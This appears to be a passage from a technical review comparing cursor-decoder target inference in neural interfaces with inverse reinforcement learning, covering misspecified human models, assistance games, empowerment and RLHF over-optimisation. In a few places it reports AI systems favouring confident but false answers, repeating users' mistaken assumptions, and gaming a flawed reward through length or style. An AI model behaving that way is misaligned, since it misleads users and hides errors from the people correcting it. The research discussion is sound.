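PRI-T, the method that infers targets from the cursor's path, uses a von Mises distribution of headings. This is Boltzmann rationality, with the cosine of the heading error as the reward. Suppose a user wants to reach the target in as few time steps as possible, so every step has a reward of −1, without discounting. The cursor moves a fixed distance ℓ per step and is at distance d from the target. If d is much larger than ℓ, a step at an angle θ to the target direction leaves a distance of about d − ℓ cos θ. The best way to continue is straight ahead, which takes (d − ℓ cos θ)/ℓ further steps, so

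Q*(θ) = −1 − (d − ℓ cos θ)/ℓ = cos θ − (1 + d/ℓ)

The term in brackets is the same for every heading and cancels when we convert values into probabilities. A Boltzmann-rational user with constant β therefore chooses headings with the density

P(θ | target) = exp(β cos θ) / ∫ exp(β cos φ) dφ = exp(β cos θ) / (2π I₀(β))

where the integral runs over all headings φ from 0 to 360 degrees. This is the von Mises distribution, with the concentration κ in the role of the rationality constant. The reward cos θ is the fraction of a step's length that brings the cursor closer to the target: 1 for a step straight at it, 0 for a step sideways and −1 for a step directly away.

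PRI-T is a form of IRL in which the observer considers only 400 reward functions, one for each grid square, and assumes the person can switch between them. Shaping creates no ambiguity because none of the 400 is a shaped version of another. The scale of the reward is still uncertain, because doubling the reward and halving κ gives the same headings. PRI-T also lowers κ near the target for geometric reasons, but a user who cared less about direction there would produce the same distribution.

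The anti-rational agent also has a counterpart, a user who wants to get away from a square but always does the opposite of what they want. This user would head for the square just like a user who wants to reach it. PRI-T excludes this user by assuming that the reward is progress towards the target and that κ is positive. This is a very safe normative assumption about someone trying to use a computer.

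However, the constant means different things in the two fields. Wilson and colleagues treat κ as a measure of noise in the decoder's output, while β in IRL describes how reliably a person chooses. Headings alone can't show whether an error came from the user's aim or from the decoder.

### How the two problems differ

| | Cursor interface in free use | Reward inference |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers observe | Neural activity, the cursor's path and sometimes clicks | States and actions, or choices between options |
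| Possible goals | Places on a screen, such as 400 squares | Any reward function, such as 400 unknown numbers for 100 states and 4 actions |
| Main source of noise | Recordings and decoder | The person's slips and biases, or reasons the observer can't see |
| Speed of correction | Within a movement lasting a second or two | After someone has seen the results of acting on the inferred reward |
| Who notices an error | The user, who sees the cursor go the wrong way | The person affected, if they can recognise a bad result |

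The list of possible goals has the largest effect on what researchers can infer from the data. A researcher who allows only 400 targets has already excluded almost everything that makes rewards ambiguous. This does little harm in cursor control, but a similar restriction on what people want from their work or their health would exclude many real preferences.

The source of the noise affects how much the model of the person matters. When a decoder adds most of the noise, researchers can measure it by telling users which target to select, and they can improve the decoder without deciding whether the user is rational. In reward inference, researchers have to attribute every unexplained choice to a mistake, a hidden reason or a preference, and the attribution depends on the behavioural model they assume.

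Reward inference can use some of the corrective feedback that a cursor user gives a decoder. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a system that acts for a person in a series of tasks. When the system surprises the person by doing worse than they would have, they demonstrate what they wanted. The system tries to keep the number of surprises small. The person corrects the system much as a cursor user steers against a bad decoder, but each correction takes a whole demonstration instead of a fraction of a second.

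The person also has to recognise when a result is bad. A labeller who prefers confident answers, even false ones, will train a reward model to favour them, and will then approve when the AI system produces more of them. Biechy and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which an assistant repeats a user's mistaken assumptions and so keeps the user from seeing evidence against them. The system could then satisfy the user every time and still have the wrong reward.

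## When the model of the person is wrong

PRI-T assumes that people steer towards the places they want to reach, and on a computer screen that assumption is unlikely to be badly wrong. Reward inference needs much more detailed assumptions about people, and some of them will be false. To use the inferred reward in practice, we need to know how false those assumptions can be before it becomes misleading.

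### What each behavioural model tolerates

Skalse and Abate answer this mathematically for the three standard models. They assume unlimited data, so any error must come from the model. They count the inferred reward as correct under a lenient standard if it has the same best policies as the true reward, and under a strict standard if it ranks all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Departures that leave the best policies right | Departures that leave the whole ranking right |
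|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best one most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple rule | A wrong α |

The optimality model is fragile because it treats every action a person takes as the best available. Boltzmann rationality is more robust. Suppose someone likes the café best, then the park, then the library, but goes to the café 50% of the time, the library 30% because it is on a familiar route, and the park 20%. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will correctly infer that they like the café best but will wrongly rank the library above the park, an error that matters only when the café is closed.

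A wrong β is harmless here because it scales all the differences in value by the same factor. But it matters when comparing different people, as with Ann and Ben, and when combining different kinds of evidence. *MAVRL* (2026) studies learning from several types of feedback and includes a test in which the simulated labeller compares options with β = 0.01 while the model uses β = 5. If two options differ in value by 1, this labeller picks the better one about 50% of the time, but the model predicts 99%. The model will therefore give nearly random comparisons far too much weight relative to the other feedback.

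All three models fail even the lenient standard if the assumed discount factor or the assumed effects of actions are wrong. But that standard requires getting the best policies exactly right, so a trivial error counts as a failure. The result leaves open whether a nearly correct discount factor gives a nearly correct reward.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

To settle this, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance d between two reward functions. It is 0 if they rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they have little to do with each other. Let f be the assumed behavioural model and g the way the person really behaves, both of which turn a reward function into a policy. The main condition for f to be "ε-robust" to g is

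if f(R₁) = g(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂

The condition requires any reward R₁ that explains the person's behaviour to be within ε of their true reward, R₂. Skalse and Abate prove that, for Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, this holds only if the person behaves exactly as the model predicts for some reward within ε of their own. These models can therefore accommodate a person who seems to want something slightly different from what they actually want, but not one who chooses in a different way than the model assumes.

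If the assumed discount factor differs even slightly from the person's, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible for any of the three standard models, as long as actions have some effect on what happens next.

An example with two time steps shows why. Suppose a person can take a course that costs them 9.1 this year and brings a benefit of 10 next year. Their discount factor is 0.9, so the course is worth −9.1 + 0.9 × 10 = −0.1 to them. Skipping it is worth 0, and with β = 1 they take such courses 47.5% of the time. The observer assumes a discount factor of 0.95 and looks for an immediate reward a and a later reward b that explain this:

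a + 0.95b = −0.1

The person's choices do not determine b. With their real discount factor, each reward that fits gives the course a value of

a + 0.9b = −0.1 − 0.05b

If the observer had assumed the right discount factor, the last term would vanish and b would make no difference. With the wrong one, a = 9.4 and b = −10 fit the choices perfectly, and describe someone who enjoys the course but is worse off later. An assistant that planned with this reward and the person's real discount factor would value the course at 0.4 and enrol them. With b = −1,000, it would value the course at 49.9. Reducing the error in the discount factor does not improve the worst case, because a b of larger magnitude can offset the reduction.

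People may not have a single discount factor. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. Most people choose to wait for the $110, but 30 days later some would rather take $100 immediately than $110 the next day, a reversal that no constant discount factor produces.

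Wrong assumptions about the effects of actions cause the same kind of error. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid, where the action "right" moves the agent straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 for each of these moves, and another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both give an average reward of 1, so they lead to the same behaviour on the slippery grid. If "right" always moves the agent straight right, the first reward function encourages the action and the second discourages it.

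Even with the right parameters, a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. If β is 1, the person chooses A 50.25% of the time when A is worth 0.01 more than B, and 49.75% of the time when B is worth 0.01 more. Someone so close to indifferent loses little from getting the wrong option, but the distance d does not account for how strong preferences are. The course example is more serious because the unknown later reward can be arbitrarily large.

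### When a small model error stays small

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion, though they also begin with a worst case. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the assumed and real action probabilities are equal and grows as they differ. They describe the reward by parameters θ and measure the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. They prove that if actions are continuous, then for any dataset there is a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose reward the observer gets badly wrong.

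Hong and colleagues give the example of a person who picks a number between 0 and 1 and prefers either low or high ones. If the person picks 0.9, the observer concludes that they like high numbers. But the person might like low numbers and also have an overwhelming attraction to a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is narrow enough, the person differs very little from the observer's model overall, but the whole difference lies around the number the observer saw them pick. Hong and colleagues think such a coincidence is unlikely in practice.

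They then add two conditions. The data must single out one set of reward parameters, and both the real and the assumed behaviour must be "strongly log-concave". Roughly, this means that the probability of an action has a single peak as the reward parameters change. For instance, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the value of chocolate must never make them prefer vanilla. With c for the strength of this property, the error then has a limit:

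average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

If c = 0.5 and the divergence is 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.08, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.28. Because the limit applies to the squared error, halving the typical error requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

The course example shows that the two papers do not contradict each other. Suppose the observer knows that the course brings a benefit of 10 next year and must infer only the cost. With the wrong discount factor of 0.95, they infer a cost of 9.6 instead of 9.1. With 0.925, they infer 9.35, so halving the error in the discount factor halves the error in the cost. Hong and colleagues' first condition rules out the free choice of b that caused the trouble before. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every possible reward, so a single bad combination of a and b violates it.

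Skalse and Abate object that real data rarely single out one reward, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish when log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem where it fails. Their limit can also be too loose to guarantee anything about the reward. For example, with discount factors of 0.90 and 0.95, four actions and rewards of at most 1, their formula allows a divergence of up to 80.

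Their experiments therefore matter more than the formula. In three small grids, a simulated person could walk to a goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer place worth 1, avoiding lava on the way. The researchers made the person either shortsighted or overconfident about not slipping. The error in the goal's inferred value grew as the person's behaviour differed more from the model, but small differences never caused large errors. The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. There, the observer had to infer the pad's location.

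The researchers also collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate these players, then mixed it in varying proportions with a near-optimal player to get models of increasing accuracy. As the models improved, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate. This is encouraging, but a researcher who improves a behavioural model by hand will not move it straight towards how people really behave like this. The reward in all these tasks also had only one unknown number, which favours the hopeful result, just as knowing the benefit of the course did.

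### Options the person never considered

An observer can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging without noticing that the shop also sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts.

Suppose the observer thinks a shopper is equally likely to value the flashy packet at 2 more than the plain one or at 2 less. With β = 1, the first kind of shopper would choose the flashy packet 88% of the time and the second kind 12%. If the observer thinks the shopper saw both packets, a purchase of the flashy one raises the probability of a taste for flashy packaging from 50% to 88%. If the observer knows that the shopper saw only the flashy packet, the probability stays at 50%, because both kinds of shopper would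 have bought it. More data make the mistake worse, and after ten such purchases an observer who wrongly assumes the shopper saw both packets each time would put the odds in favour of a taste for flashy packaging at about 485 million to 1.

Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes through grids containing lava, and measured how much worse an observer did than if it had known which routes were available. The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake about the options. The average loss was high only when the person's options didn't include the best route, and the person's actual options and the ones the observer assumed each included routes that the other lacked. In that case the average was 2.06, slightly more than the reward for reaching the goal.

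In one such case, the person had two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The observer didn't know about the worse route and wrongly believed there were several shorter routes with less lava. It concluded that the person wanted a long walk through lava, when the person was trying to avoid one.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since this makes the worst situation less likely. This approach does not help with the peanuts, where the observer mistakenly assumed an option that the shopper did not have. If the person does something the observer thought impossible, the observer can at least detect that its assumptions are wrong and fall back on a cautious policy.

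### What biases can reveal

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational person is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, provided the observer knows how the person is irrational. In one of their simulations, a driver had to merge into traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their preferences about speed. One who planned only three steps ahead pulled out to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged normally otherwise. An observer could therefore learn more about what the shortsighted driver wanted, even though that driver made a worse decision.

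The observer had to distinguish four reward functions, which takes 2 bits of information. The shortsighted driver's behaviour supplied about 1 bit and the farsighted driver's less than 0.01 bits. In small random environments, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality that the researchers tested were, at some strength, more informative than perfect rationality. The exception was a model of how people perceive gains and losses.

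The advantage disappears if the observer has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its inferences were often worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In the peanut example, an observer who wrongly reaches 88% will confidently buy the wrong packet, which is worse than staying uncertain at 50%. An observer that knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong often still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. It could even use the wrong formula for shortsightedness and still gain from allowing for it.

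All of this evidence comes from simulated people with one bias at a time. The researchers explain that real people have a mixture of biases, some unknown, and that experimenters would have no independent record of what those people wanted. Brain-computer interface researchers have the same difficulty checking their labels.

### Learning how a person plans

An obvious way to avoid the harm of assuming the wrong bias is to learn the person's biases from data. Shah and colleagues tried this with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and predicts what the person will do. They simulated twelve kinds of people in small mazes, including shortsighted, overconfident and underconfident people, with and without random mistakes.

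In one version, the network first learned from 7,000 mazes in which the reward was known, much as a cursor decoder learns from instructed targets. The researchers then kept the network fixed and inferred the rewards that best explained behaviour in 1,000 more mazes. In a second version, with no known rewards, the network first learned to imitate an optimal planner, and the researchers then adjusted its planning and the inferred rewards together.

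Averaged over all twelve kinds of people, an optimal planner using the inferred rewards obtained 89.5% of the maximum reward with the first version and 86.4% with the second. Using the same type of network but assuming Boltzmann rationality gave 79.7%, and assuming optimality gave 67.0%.

The second version depended on starting from an optimal planner. Without that step, the inferred rewards were almost useless, at 2.6%. Yet the network predicted what an optimal person would do in new mazes better than any other version, getting 72.4% of actions right compared with 63.6%. This illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's problem that a method can predict behaviour well while attributing it to the wrong goals.

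The flexibility also reduced performance when people really were optimal. Networks that learned how people plan recovered between 86 and 89% of the reward, while an exact planning algorithm recovered 98.1%. The exact algorithm also did well with most biased people who made no random mistakes, because they usually still reached the best square. But it recovered only 8.7% when otherwise optimal people chose with Boltzmann noise. In these mazes, allowing for random mistakes mattered more than identifying the bias. Better networks might narrow the gap with the exact algorithm, but researchers would still have to assume that people plan in the same way across tasks.

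A narrower remedy is to learn only what the person believes about the consequences of their actions, as in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018). Hong and colleagues report that learning these beliefs made the inferred rewards more accurate. Suppose a Lunar Lander player keeps landing three metres short of a pad that the observer can't see. An observer that assumes the player understands gravity will place the pad three metres too close. A few practice landings on a visible pad would show that the player always lands three metres short, and the observer could correct for this. The study of monkeys' internal models used known targets in the same way.

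Learning a person's beliefs needs less data than learning their whole way of planning, but it attributes every systematic error to a false belief. If the player lands short because they like to keep away from the edge of the screen, the correction will be wrong as soon as the pad is somewhere else. Beliefs also change with practice, so the correction can go out of date.

### Staying uncertain and asking

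An assistant can also avoid relying on a single inferred reward. In an assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a person and an assistant try to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The assistant assigns a probability to each possible reward and can ask a question when the answer would be useful enough to justify asking.

Suppose a customer writes "I can't make Friday", and the assistant estimates a 70% chance that they want a refund and a 30% chance that they want a different date. The right action is worth 1 and the wrong one −2. Refunding immediately is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.1 on average. Asking first leads to the right action, but the customer's effort in answering reduces its value by 0.2, to 0.8. The assistant should ask unless it is more than about 93% sure what the customer wants.

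*AssistanceZero* (2025) contrasts assistance games with ordinary RLHF, which rewards single responses that people rate highly and so discourages an assistant from asking questions or expressing doubt. Assistance games also remove an incentive to deceive, because the assistant's success depends on what the person wants rather than on their rating. But they are hard to solve. In a house-building game, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm easily built a house when given the plan but had trouble helping someone whose plan it had not been given.

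Two papers from September 2026 apply similar ideas to assistants built on language models. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* describes the user's possible intentions in ordinary language instead of as numerical rewards, and calculates whether a question is worth asking. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, a customer-service agent samples one plausible reading of the user's goal at a time, and then possible next actions for that reading. The agent needs to ask the user if the right action depends on the reading, but looking something up may be more useful if the right action is unclear even for a fixed reading.

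An assistant that can ask questions still needs a model of the person to decide how uncertain it is. If the assistant in the example wrongly believes there is a 95% chance the customer wants a refund, it will issue one without asking and average 0.1 instead of 0.8. The observer who is sure about the peanuts at odds of 485 million to 1 will never ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* accounts for this in its tests by giving the assistant a model of the user that differs from the simulated user it talks to. This is more realistic than letting the assistant know exactly how the user behaves, though real users may differ from both the model and the simulated user.

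People can also make their goals clear through their actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies tasks where a person has several equally good actions and can choose the one that best reveals their goal. Suppose the left and middle roads are equally quick ways to the café, and the middle and right roads are equally quick ways to the park. Someone who wants the robot to understand them will go left for the café and right for the park, which takes no longer than the middle road. If the robot expects this, it can identify the goal from one step. A robot that expects only Boltzmann-rational behaviour would remain partly unsure, because a person going to the park might take the left road by mistake.

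This works only if the person is trying to be informative. Someone who goes left out of habit will mislead a robot that treats every choice as a signal. It also requires an action that suits only one goal, and the analysis does not yet cover tasks where several goals share their best actions.

### Helping without knowing the goal

A more radical remedy is to avoid inferring a reward at all and simply give the person more control over what happens. Researchers call a person's control in this sense empowerment, and define it as the most information that their actions could carry about the resulting situation:

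empowerment = max I(a; s′)

The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose the action a, and s′ is the situation that follows. Suppose someone must leave a room through one of four doors, three of which are locked. Only one outcome is possible, so their empowerment is 0 bits. If an assistant unlocks the other three doors, the person's empowerment rises to 2 bits, and the assistant doesn't have to guess where they want to go.

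A drawback of maximising empowerment is that every distinguishable outcome counts equally. Four doors to identical cupboards score as well as four doors to the places the person cares about most. The assistant may also keep reopening a door that the person closed on purpose, because a commitment reduces what they can do next. It still needs information about which actions the person can perform, since an unlocked door at the top of a staircase gives no extra control to someone who can't climb stairs.

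The mutual information in *First Contact*, a related measure, also undervalued helpful assistance in the spacecraft game. Empowerment suits situations where the person mainly needs their options preserved. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* also describes its robot as empowering the user, but that robot first identifies the goal.

### Which mistakes are harmless in a neural interface

A cursor interface and a reward inference system can make the same mistake about a person with very different results:

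| What the observer gets wrong | Training a cursor decoder | Inferring a reward |
|---|---|---|
| How much the person values the future | No effect if reaching the target is all that matters | Can reverse a preference |
| What the person expects their actions to do | Refitting brings the decoder closer to what the user expects | Looks like a different preference |
| Which options the person noticed | The label is still right, because the user did head there | Looks as if the person rejected what they missed |
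| A consistent distortion of every action | The fit absorbs it | Depends on whether the distortion also changes the ranking |

Skalse and Abate's analysis supports the first row. If reward comes only from a single transition, such as arriving at the target, the discount factor does not affect which policies are best. Restricting the possible goals to places on a screen therefore removes a problem that has no general solution in IRL.

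The third row reflects a difference in purpose. A user who clicks on a link without noticing a better one next to it chooses poorly, but their neural activity still corresponds to a movement towards the link they clicked. The decoder only has to learn how that activity relates to movement. A system that infers what the user likes to read would infer the wrong preference from the same click.

The decoder is sometimes worse off than an IRL system. If a user steers around a menu, straight-line labels are wrong for much of the movement, while an IRL system that includes the menu in its model can treat the detour as evidence that the user wants to avoid the menu. Each method is vulnerable where it has to fill in something it did not observe, which is the movement for the decoder and the reason for the movement for IRL.

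### What happens when a system optimises the inferred reward

The largest difference appears when the system is in use. Suppose a decoder makes an independent error in each of 100 time steps, with a standard deviation of 1. The average error over the whole movement has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the user steers against what remains. Now suppose an AI system chooses among 100 equally good plans, and its estimate of each plan's value has an independent error of the same size. Because it picks the plan with the highest estimate, it picks the one it overestimates most, by about 2.5 on average.

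*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a formula for this in RLHF. It divides the learned reward r into the true probability q that people will find a response acceptable and a misleading feature s, such as length:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here α is the share of the reward that reflects what people really want. After training, the system gives each response a probability proportional to

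π₀ exp(r/λ)

where π₀ is its probability before training, and a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Suppose response A is acceptable 80% of the time and B 60%, but B has the misleading feature (s = 1) and A does not (s = 0). With α = 0.7, the rewards are 0.56 for A and 0.72 for B. If the system initially produces each half of the time, 70% of its responses are acceptable. With λ = 1 this falls to 69%, with λ = 0.1 to 63%, and with λ = 0.01 to 60%, because the system then almost always chooses B. The reward model has not changed. Stronger optimisation has turned a small flaw into a large one.

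A reward model can therefore predict people's past choices well and still be a poor goal to optimise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that the model has to be reliable for the kinds of output that optimisation will favour, which may be rare in the data people have already judged. Optimising an unreliable model typically produces repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated answers. One remedy is to penalise outputs whose reward estimate is uncertain. This makes the system more cautious, but it also discourages good but unusual answers, and it works only if the system can tell where its estimate is unreliable.

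New environments cause similar trouble because, as Hong and colleagues point out, some will magnify even a slight error in the reward. Their limit therefore applies to the reward's parameters and does not guarantee good behaviour in other environments. *GIFT* (2026) addresses this for robots by interpreting demonstrations as signs of a more general intention that should carry over to new settings. That intention is also inferred, and a wrong one would carry over just as easily.

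*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes going back to people for new judgments as the AI system changes. Researchers train a reward model on all the human judgments so far and train the system to maximise its reward. They then show people what the system does, and people point out bad behaviour and better alternatives. Researchers add these corrections to the reward model's data and repeat the process. As with closed-loop calibration, the reason is that the data have to come from the situations the current system ends up in.

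But correcting an AI system is harder than compensating for a bad decoder. When a cursor drifts left, the user can push right without knowing what is wrong with the decoder. Someone correcting an AI system has to recognise what is wrong and describe something better. A labeller who prefers confident answers, even false ones, will not see those false answers as errors to correct.
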